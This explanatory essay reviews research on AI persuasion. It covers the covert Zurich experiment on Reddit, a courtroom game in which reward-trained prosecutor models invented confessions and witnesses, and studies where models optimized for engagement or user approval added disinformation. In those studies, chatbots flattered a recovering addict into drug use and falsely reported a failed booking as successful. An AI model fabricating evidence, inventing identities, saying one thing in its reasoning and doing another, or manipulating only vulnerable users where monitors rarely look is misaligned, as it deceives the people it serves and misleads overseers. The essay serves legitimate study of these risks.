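The deleted posts are a more serious problem because they made up 55% of the total. Someone who deletes a post early may never award a delta, so excluding deleted posts would raise the success rate. That wouldn't matter if the human baseline also excluded them, but this is unclear from the draft. If the three conditions were about equal in size, their average success rate was 14.6%, or roughly 70 deltas from 478 posts. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the rate across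 all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, still about two and a half times the human rate.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) quoted the totals that the researchers gave on Reddit, 137 deltas on 1,783 comments, which work out to a similar figure of 7.7%. The AI accounts probably did persuade people more often than the average human commenter, but the draft's claim that they were three to six times as persuasive may be too high.

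Speed is a less likely explanation. The accounts replied quickly, and early replies earn more deltas on this forum, but the team reported that its results held when it controlled for the time between post and comment.

### Complaint and release

The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The team told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators told the forum in April 2025 and complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had approved to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws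 fire for ethics concerns*, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which other researchers have since analyzed.

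### What the accounts wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, studied 1,532 comments from the archive. The comments came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label the tactics in each comment.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, correction or reframing | 93.3% |
| Appeal to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
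| Concession, agreement or acknowledgment | 72.6% |
| Appeal to the speaker's own experience | 64.7% |
| First-person claim to an identity | 42.9% |
| Emotion in place of reasoning | 19.8% |
| Appeal to formal training or expertise | 3.9% |

Since a machine wrote the comments, every first-person identity in them was invented. The share of comments that claimed one is lower than the "over two-thirds" that Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract gives for comments involving identity, because that figure also includes comments that only mentioned someone else's identity. Even a reference to "teenagers" or "Europeans" could count as such a mention.

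Appeals to experience were more common than claims to an identity, probably because a writer can say "I've seen this happen" without claiming to be anyone in particular. Those experiences were also invented. When they are included, about two-thirds of the comments relied on something that had never happened to the writer.

Formal credentials were rare, even though a model can write "I'm a doctor" as easily as "I've been a patient". Posters may find experience more convincing than qualifications, and the judge may have had the same preference. But the planned prompt mentioned past experiences and personal stories, not qualifications, so the models may just have been following instructions.

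Of the comments, 74.8% cited something outside the speaker's own life, so most weren't just emotional personal stories. The shares for disagreement and concession imply that at least 66% of comments contained both. A typical reply therefore conceded a point to the poster, disagreed with the rest, and supported its argument with an outside source, an invented experience or both. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't check whether the sources existed or supported the claims, so the 74.8% measures only how often the accounts appealed to evidence.

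For their emotion figure, they counted a comment only when an emotional response replaced analysis, not when emotional language accompanied a sound argument. Of the eight kinds of faulty reasoning they looked for, this was the seventh most common. The most common, at 43.8%, was treating a vivid case as evidence that something happens often, and an invented anecdote could easily supply such a case. Confirmation bias, which they emphasize in the abstract, came fifth, at 24.4%.

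The reliability of the labels depends on the category. Two people checked 400 of the model's judgments about kinds of faulty reasoning and agreed with about 95%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers had used the same examples to improve the instructions. The checkers agreed with the model least on emotion. They were more likely than the model to say that feeling had replaced reasoning, so 19.8% may be too low. For identities, the researchers reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors. For appeals to authority, including experience and outside sources, they relied on an earlier validation of the same method.

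Jaidka and Ahmed also contrast the accounts with human commenters, who made far fewer claims to authority and disagreed less in earlier studies. But they didn't compare comments within the same threads, and the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. That rule may explain much of the disagreement.

The archive doesn't identify the condition or model behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't link the tactics to deltas. Their figures therefore describe what the system produced, but not which parts of it worked.

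Nor can the posted comments show whether the tournament favored invented identities. If the judge had no preference, about 43% of the original drafts must have contained one. But suppose that whenever a draft with an invented identity met a draft without one, the judge chose the invented identity 60% of the time. If s is the share of drafts with an invented identity at the start of a round, then

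share after the round = s² + 1.2s(1 − s).

Starting from 26%, the share would rise to 30%, 34%, 39% and then 43%. The same archive could therefore come from a neutral judge choosing among drafts with many invented people, or from a mildly biased judge choosing among drafts with far fewer. The 15 losing drafts for each post would distinguish these two cases, but the archive contains only the winners.

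### Machines or free invention

Two days after his first post about the experiment, Willison objected to its central comparison. The models could make up a biography, while most forum users presumably stick to their own. The result might therefore show that debaters, human or machine, do better when they are free to invent personal stories.

The Reddit experiment's three conditions differed in the information the models had about the poster and in how the team had trained them, but none prohibited personas. The experiment also had no group of people who were permitted to lie.

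It is still possible to ask how powerful the invented identities would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose that comments without one won deltas at the human rate of 2.7%. If 42.9% of comments had one, and the average success rate was 14.6%, then

0.571 × 2.7% + 0.429 × r = 14.6%,

which gives r, the success rate of comments with an invented identity, as about 30%. That is eleven times the human rate. Counting every comment that appealed to personal experience lowers the required rate to 21%. Using the worst-case average of 6.6% for the deleted posts, with the original 42.9%, lowers it to 12%.

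Stories seem to have a much smaller effect when people tell them. In Nabhani and colleagues' study of the forum, a story raised the odds of a delta by 86%. If an invented identity did the same, comments without one would have won deltas about 11% of the time, still four times the human rate. But an invented story fitted to the poster may well work better than a real one, and the calculation assumes that the archive resembles the 478 posts in the analysis. Even so, personas probably explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from choosing the best of 16 drafts, which few people on Reddit do.

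A study with a different design also suggests that AI doesn't need a false biography to out-persuade humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI prompted to persuade by providing information was more persuasive than laypeople who had come through their own four-round persuasion tournament.

Large effects on r/ChangeMyView may not carry over to people who haven't asked anyone to change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. These participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was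 trying to persuade them, whereas the Reddit posters had invited persuasion but didn't know that some of it came from a machine.

Two more conditions would have made the Zurich experiment a much better test. In one, the same models would write 16 drafts for the same judge, but under a rule against claiming any identity or experience. Comparing this condition with the generic one would show how much the freedom to invent a speaker added to persuasiveness, and comparing it with the human baseline would show the models' advantage without that freedom. In the other, the prompt would ask for a persuasive reply without mentioning personas. If invented people still appeared, and appeared more often among the winners than among the drafts, that would be evidence that selection for persuasiveness favors them even when the prompt doesn't explicitly permit them.

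## What happens when models are trained on belief change alone

The Reddit experiment didn't show whether a model would invent people or facts without permission. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this in their courtroom game. They told the prosecutor model to "Be honest about what you present", then trained it with a reward that didn't depend on honesty. Nobody suggested lying, so if the model fabricated more during training, the reward was the likely cause.

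### The prosecutor's reward

The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. In each trial, the prosecutor received a summary of the case and a numbered list of evidence that the juror couldn't see. The juror explained its probability of guilt after each of the three speeches, so the prosecutor could see what had failed to convince. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and tested on another 100. The reward for a trial was

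reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score,

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the juror's belief shift, as before, and the format score encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and argument correctly. Apart from the formatting bonus, the only way to earn more is to leave the juror surer of guilt. The prompt described a wrongful conviction as a loss for the prosecution, but the reward paid for one at the full rate.

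The list also makes it possible to count fabrications, because a witness who appears in neither the list nor the case summary must be invented. A second copy of the juror model compared each argument with the list. It counted a claim as a fabrication only if it added something specific, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It excluded unjustified conclusions and put distortions of listed evidence in a separate category, so the count is conservative. Human reviewers who checked 30 games agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on dishonest or coercive tactics.

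The same model served as juror and fact-checker. It could usually spot an invented witness when it had the list, but as a juror it had only the prosecutor's claims to rely on.

### What the prosecutor learned

After 100 training steps, the average belief shift with a stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so the trained models were close to the maximum. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per game, meaning tactics that Wei and colleagues class as distorting or coercive.

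One example shows how the juror's doubts can guide the lies. Two men stood accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had invited to supper. In its first speech, the trained prosecutor mostly used real evidence: a constable had found the clothes under a bed, and the men had denied seeing the bag. The juror's belief in their guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.45, but the juror noted that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. In its second speech, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession from one of the men: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented surveillance video from the pub, which was impossible because the trials in the collection ended in 1913.

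The juror had asked for stronger proof but could not check it, so its skepticism rewarded the model for inventing evidence. Demanding overwhelming evidence protects a listener only if giving false evidence carries some risk. Consistent with this explanation, by the end of training the smaller model used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one.

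The experiment also made lying unusually effective. The researchers told the juror that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that whatever it revealed was "always true". A juror who accepts this should treat an invented confession as a real one. Because the researchers built in the premise that deception changes beliefs, the experiment is better evidence of what an optimizer does when lies work than of how often they work. Few listeners outside a game have such an assurance, but many are in much the same position when a stranger describes a document they can't see.

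Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models outside the courtroom, as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Although neither task had been part of training, the models fabricated substantially more in both than they had before training. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

### Authority, threats and guilt

The three tactics that grew most were false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion. Misrepresentation means distorting real evidence. In the theft case, the prosecutor claimed that only one defendant could enter the room where the clothes were, although the key was on the outside of the door. Belief coercion means telling the juror what to believe, for example that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. "Coercion" is a strong word for this, since human prosecutors routinely tell juries what to conclude.

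None of the three tactics is an invented identity, meaning a false claim about who the speaker is. The closest tactic in the study is authority impersonation, which means speaking as an authority, such as the court, that is entitled to give the juror orders. It was among the six most used of the 11 misaligned tactics, but Wei and colleagues don't single it out as one that grew. Threats and social punishment, which means forcing someone to conform through group pressure, weren't among the six.

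A prosecutor has little reason to invent a personal background, because the juror already knows who is speaking and the prosecutor's own life isn't evidence. The model playing the prosecutor invented other people's expertise instead. In a forgery case, it said that a forensic document examiner had matched the forged bills to tools, ink and paper in the defendant's possession. It also described bank records and a confession under oath, none of which were on the list of evidence. The juror was already 92% sure of guilt before that speech, but more certainty still earned the model more reward, so inventing more evidence could still raise its reward.

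The study provides even less evidence about emotional manipulation. Wei and colleagues count appeals to guilt, fear and anger as legitimate, along with emotional storytelling and time pressure, so their total for misaligned tactics would not have risen if training had made guilt trips more common. The results strongly support the claim that a belief-shift reward encourages fabrication, but they leave the claim about emotional pressure mostly untested.

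### Honest tactics also paid

An increase in dishonest tactics during training doesn't prove that the reward favored them over honest ones, since both might have become more common. Wei and colleagues therefore looked at which of 42 tactics, 31 of them legitimate, were associated with a high final probability of guilt in 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. In some games, they prompted the prosecutor to use a single tactic, which ensured that rare ones appeared often enough to study.

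A simple comparison would be misleading, because some cases are easier to prove and some prompts produce better speeches. For each game, the researchers recorded the juror's final belief and whether a given tactic appeared. They subtracted from both the part that the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model could explain, then correlated what was left:

adjusted correlation = Corr(tactic use − expected use, final belief − expected belief).

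If jurors usually end a strong case at 0.9 confidence, inventing a witness earns credit only if the juror ends up above 0.9.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations, but several legitimate tactics also had high ones. These included logical argument and anchoring, which gives the listener an early reference point for later judgments. The score rewarded both good logic and invented evidence, so training could favor whichever was easier to find and use. As in the budget model, invention was easier, because a model can always make up another witness, while a logical argument is limited to the evidence on the list.

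The correlations don't show how much each tactic changed the juror's belief. The prosecutor saw that belief after every turn, and it may have been more likely to announce a 90% probability of guilt when the juror was nearly there already. Belief coercion would then look more persuasive than it was. Fabrication could look less persuasive than it was, if the prosecutor resorted to it when the juror wouldn't move.

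### Lies and mistakes

A model that fabricates a claim may know the claim has no basis, or it may have lost track of the evidence. To separate deception from mistakes, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. One version of the question gave the case and the evidence without mentioning the earlier argument. The other returned the model to the trial just before it made the claim, and had the judge interrupt with a question that it must answer truthfully.

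Models sometimes accepted a fabrication as true and sometimes identified it as false, which suggests that in the latter cases they could have known it was false when they made it. Any given model found fabrications from later in training easier to recognize, perhaps because the models had moved from small embellishments to inventing surveillance video. But later versions of a model were worse at recognizing the same set of fabrications. Training on belief shift had apparently made models less able to tell evidence from invention, as well as less inclined to stick to the evidence.

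The models also made more errors when they answered as prosecutor. Wei and colleagues suggest that the pressure of the role increases hallucination. A model may also have given the judge a false answer to protect its case. This is less of a concern when the question was asked outside the trial, because the model had no case to defend.

Whether a model fabricates deliberately or by mistake makes little difference to the listener and doesn't change the reward. But a designer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which it is, because teaching the model to recognize its fabrications should help only if they are mistakes.

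### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

The simplest remedy was to give the prosecutor a full list of permitted and forbidden tactics. Before training on belief shift, this reduced the number of misaligned tactics per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Wei and colleagues then trained some models on 614 games without a misaligned tactic, written by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. The reduction before belief-shift training ranged from 16% to 45%, depending on the model and the source of the examples.

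Most of this improvement faded once belief-shift training began, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one trial, a model was given the full list of rules, but its reward didn't depend on following them. It wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter dated November 1, 1849. It said the letter was written a week before an assault, which the case summary dated to November 3.

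A direct penalty worked better. The new reward was

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × (number of different misaligned tactics).

| Training with the penalty, after 200 steps | Change in misaligned tactics | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with rules only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with rules only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
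| Qwen3-8B with rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than under the original reward, which had raised the belief shift by about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger. In the theft case, a model trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples relied on the evidence from the list, which was enough for a fairly strong honest case. The stubborn juror moved to 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second, then voted to convict.

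The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because a lie can gain more than the penalty subtracts. Suppose an honest speech would leave the juror's belief at 0.45 and an invented confession would raise it to 0.95. The lie gains 0.5 and the penalty subtracts 0.3, so the model still scores 0.2 higher by lying. The penalty also applies per tactic, not per lie, so once the prosecutor has invented a confession, it can add a witness, a letter and a bank record with no further penalty. A line that tells the juror what to believe probably gains much less than 0.3, so the model has more reason to drop it.

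Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to recognize fabrications while it continued to learn from the original reward. The models became nearly perfect at the recognition test but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty, by contrast, made the models behave better but did little to improve their ability to spot fabrications. The models therefore can't have fabricated mainly out of ignorance, even though some of their false claims were mistakes.

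The pattern held for a model with 14 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't train anything larger. They cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics to negotiate better prices from suppliers. The test shows that larger models can use such tactics too, but it doesn't show how they would respond to this kind of training.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

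Because a prosecutor's job is to obtain convictions, lying might seem like part of the role. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used more ordinary tasks. Models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt told the model to stay true to its source.

For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority chose and discarded the other. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. These choices aren't quite belief shifts, but the reward still depended only on the audience's response and not on the source text.

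The table gives the second method's results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o flagged misleading sales pitches and, in the other two tasks, any figure or statistic that wasn't in the source.

| | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
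| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six rows. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which makes the effects seem larger. In their abstract, they report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. That result is for Qwen on social media, where flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 in a test set of 1,024. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the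 second from Qwen.

The increases are much smaller than in the courtroom, where nearly every game with a stubborn juror ended up containing a fabrication. The training was probably much weaker, since it went through the examples once and compared only two drafts at a time, which gave a rare tactic few chances to be chosen. Honest arguments were also easier to find than they are for a prosecutor with a weak case, because a product description written to sell a watch case already contains reasons to buy it.

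Llama's social media posts are a clear exception, since they became more popular with the simulated audience while containing fewer invented figures. Results also depended on how the audience was simulated. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

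Populist language is the closest these tests come to measuring emotional appeal. With the original audience, the share of campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One candidate went from being a "defender of our Constitution" to opposing an assault on it by the "radical progressive left", and the change did not reduce the candidate's support in the simulated vote. Such language isn't always manipulative, because a candidate may honestly believe that there is an assault, but here a model added it to a biography it had been instructed to follow.

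### When the reward is approval

Emotional tactics appeared more clearly in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to please simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' ratings. Another model played the user and rated each reply on a ten-point scale, according to their online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the new version.

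In one conversation after training, a chef recovering from heroin addiction asked whether to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit. The chatbot called him an amazing chef, said the drug unlocked his creative genius and encouraged him to take it. In another conversation, a couple wanted a restaurant table for their anniversary. The booking system returned an error message with a warning not to give false information, but the chatbot congratulated them on a successful reservation.

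Both replies feign warmth. The second also contains a fabrication that the user wouldn't discover until they reached the restaurant, after they had rated the conversation. The model was rewarded for approval rather than for changing beliefs, so this is evidence about a related score. But a chatbot that tells a hesitant person what they hope to hear also moves them toward a decision, and in some tests the simulated users acted on its advice.

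The most worrying result is that even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Averaging the reward over all users encourages this, because a model that flattered every bad idea would lose points with the other 98%, and flattering only the vulnerable users avoids that loss. Selective harm is also hard to find, since someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable user.

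Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using a language model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others. Safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering was somewhat more effective, but it sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

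### Listeners that are models

In all of these studies, the listeners that shaped the training were language models. Wei and colleagues list this first among their limitations. Some of El and Zou's listeners had the personalities of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. If models and people find different things persuasive, a persuader trained on models will learn the wrong things about what persuades people.

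The difference appears to be large. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, in which one reply had won a delta and the other hadn't. They had eight models play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18.

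Some of the errors involve identity and emotion. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded the real posters 42% of the time but the models only 24% of the time. Replies that combined emotion with signs of credibility, such as experience, expertise or an authoritative source, persuaded the models more often than the posters, at 49% against 43%. Both comparisons rest on a small share of the replies, since most people on the forum also give reasons. Replies that combined emotion, credibility and reasons were much more common, and they also persuaded the models more often, at 66% against 57%.

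*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found a similar preference in a very different task, in which language models graded answers to math problems. The researchers added persuasive remarks to the answers and checked whether the marks rose. Appeals to identity raised the average mark in 20 of 24 combinations of model and problem set, appeals to authority in 18 and appeals to pity in only 7.

Training on simulated listeners may therefore push models more toward claimed experience and false expertise, and less toward emotional pressure, than training on people would. This could be why the courtroom model invented forensic experts and confessions more readily than threats. The same training with human jurors might produce fewer invented experts and more emotional appeals, such as stories about a grieving widow.

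A result that holds with a second simulated listener may still not hold with people. Wei and colleagues repeated their comparison of remedies with a juror model from a different company, DeepSeek, and saw similar trends. But Chen and colleagues found that models agree with each other considerably more than they agree with people, so two models can easily share the same mistake. Small changes to a model's instructions can also change its judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a failed reply in 38% of its judgments when it played the original poster, but in 9% when it only had to predict the poster's reaction. The listeners used in training usually play a role, which may make them easier to persuade.

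People can also check claims in ways that these listeners couldn't. A human juror would know that a nineteenth-century pub had no surveillance cameras, and a customer can look up what a watch case is made of. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications for this reason.

Thirty-eight people compared one trained model's sales pitches with the untrained model's for 49 products, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so what the model learned from simulated customers seems to work on real people too. The result is less certain than 925 independent answers would be, because each participant made about 25 choices. People must have preferred the trained model mainly for reasons other than deception, since at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. Hackenburg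 and colleagues provide a better test of selection for persuasiveness, because their reward model learned from people and chose replies for people.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes a simulated listener's belief during a conversation instead of waiting for the result. Models trained this way persuaded more successfully than models trained on the outcome alone, even with listeners they hadn't met in training. They also learned to find out what a listener thought before trying to change it. But the extra rewards track changes in belief, so a false argument still receives the same reward as a true one that changes the listener's belief equally at the same moment.

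The objection to simulated listeners will be weaker wherever the real listeners are also models. El and Zou describe a market in which a buyer's AI assistant reads product descriptions written by a seller's AI. A seller's AI trained on simulated customers would be trained on much the same kind of listener it has to persuade. If the buyer's assistant is swayed by credentials as easily as the models in these tests, and cannot check them, an invented expert could work better on the assistant than on the buyer.

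## Which tactic wins in which setting

In the largest trials so far among people who expected to talk to a machine, chatbots persuaded best by making many factual claims, most of them true, rather than by inventing lives or applying emotional pressure. Optimizing for persuasion in that setting would therefore do little to encourage invented personal stories, such as one about a dead brother. Readers of an anonymous forum don't expect to talk to a machine, which may explain why the Zurich accounts relied so heavily on invented people.

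### Eight instructions to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six each named a strategy: present facts and evidence, tell stories and share personal experiences, show that other people agree, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing (as deep canvassers do), or use the techniques of British parliamentary debate. The last described all six strategies and let the chatbot choose. Participants had read a consent form saying that they might talk with an AI model.

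The instruction to use facts shifted beliefs by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the plain instruction. The next best instruction beat the plain one by only 1.4 points, so even a model free to choose its strategies did worse than one told to concentrate on facts. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing relies partly on exchanging real experiences, which a chatbot doesn't have.

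The instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce larger belief shifts. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional shift. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in belief shift across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for public use. These figures don't prove that each fact adds to the shift, because an instruction to use evidence also changes a model's tone and the order of its arguments.

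Tailoring the argument to the listener added very little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, some of which gave the model the listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. On average these added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5, and none added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. Neither study tested tailoring the speaker's invented identity, for example by claiming to be a nurse to one listener and a landlord to the next.

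### What selection found

Best-of-n selection is closer to optimization, since the reward model chose replies by their predicted effect on belief. It added 2.3 points to a shift of 7.3 in open-weight models. In the companies' own models it added only 0.6 points to 9.8, perhaps because the drafts to choose from were more alike. Training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The Zurich team's model trained on winning comments was also disappointing.

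The reward model's success adds only partial evidence that facts persuade. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, or 15%. The reward model must have selected for something else too, such as claims that answered the listener's particular doubts, or better wording.

For each reply, the reward model also chose only among drafts written from the same instruction, so it could pick the best of a dozen stories but couldn't switch from stories to statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues expect selecting across instructions to work better. It would also better test which tactic an optimizer finds.

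Their last analysis comes closer to that test. They used the results to predict which combinations of model, instruction, training and personalization would persuade most, then looked at the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive.

| | Average conversation | 500 predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
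| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough count of accurate and inaccurate claims per conversation. The most persuasive conversations contained about three times as many accurate claims as the average one (15.5 versus 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate claims (6.6 versus 0.9).

False claims seem to have increased because the models made more claims overall, not because they persuaded better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It shifted people's beliefs 0.7 points less than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is weak, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. The comparison across all conditions is better evidence.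 It found that the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict a larger shift once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

If true and false claims persuade equally well, an outcome-only score neither favors nor penalizes false ones. When making more claims raises the score, optimizing for it can therefore produce fabrication once the true claims run out.

### Faster than a debating champion

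In the 2026 trials reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI again told to supply information beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and stood to win up to £1,000. They typed replies of 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

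The researchers then slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and cut their replies to about the debaters' length. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI's advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. This suggests that the AI had been winning mainly through information, though the restrictions also reduced everything else in its messages.

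The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching had raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Apparently, either each claim these human experts made was more persuasive, or something else in their conversations persuaded people.

The human persuaders didn't find a better tactic than facts either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a randomized test of storytelling, but it gives no sign that the AI was missing a large advantage from stories.

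Listeners provided almost no check on accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Listeners could in principle look up most of these claims, but they have little time to do so when they hear several new ones every minute or two.

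In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. Its listeners gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else, while the canvassers' listeners gave 7 pence more. Listeners also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but facts about a child's treatment can move people without added pressure, which makes guilt-tripping less necessary when an optimizer finds such facts.

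A tactic that depends on volume works only if people keep reading. The participants in these trials were paid, and the typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the results of such studies have not carried over to the real world. If most people outside a study would leave after two messages, optimizing for persuasion there might favor a short, vivid story over 37 claims.

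### Voters who expected to be persuaded

Elections are a harder test because most voters already have a preference and have heard many of the arguments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the candidate the model argued for rose by two or three points out of 100.

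Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, that the researchers examined 27 strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Rare tactics are hard to assess, and the models were instructed to stay respectful and factual, so these results show little about what deliberate emotional pressure could achieve.

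Lin and colleagues tested the value of facts directly by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. In Canada, the ban clearly weakened conversations in favor of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, which raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 2.5 percentage points instead of the usual 7.2. The ban made no significant difference to vote choice in conversations supporting his opponent, Mark Carney, or either of the Polish candidates, but the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

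In the elections studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in every country, even though they were told to be factual. The less accurate side gained no obvious advantage in the United States, where pro-Trump conversations raised his vote share among participants by 1.4 points and pro-Harris conversations raised hers by 2.1. The candidates differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it is consistent with the finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones.

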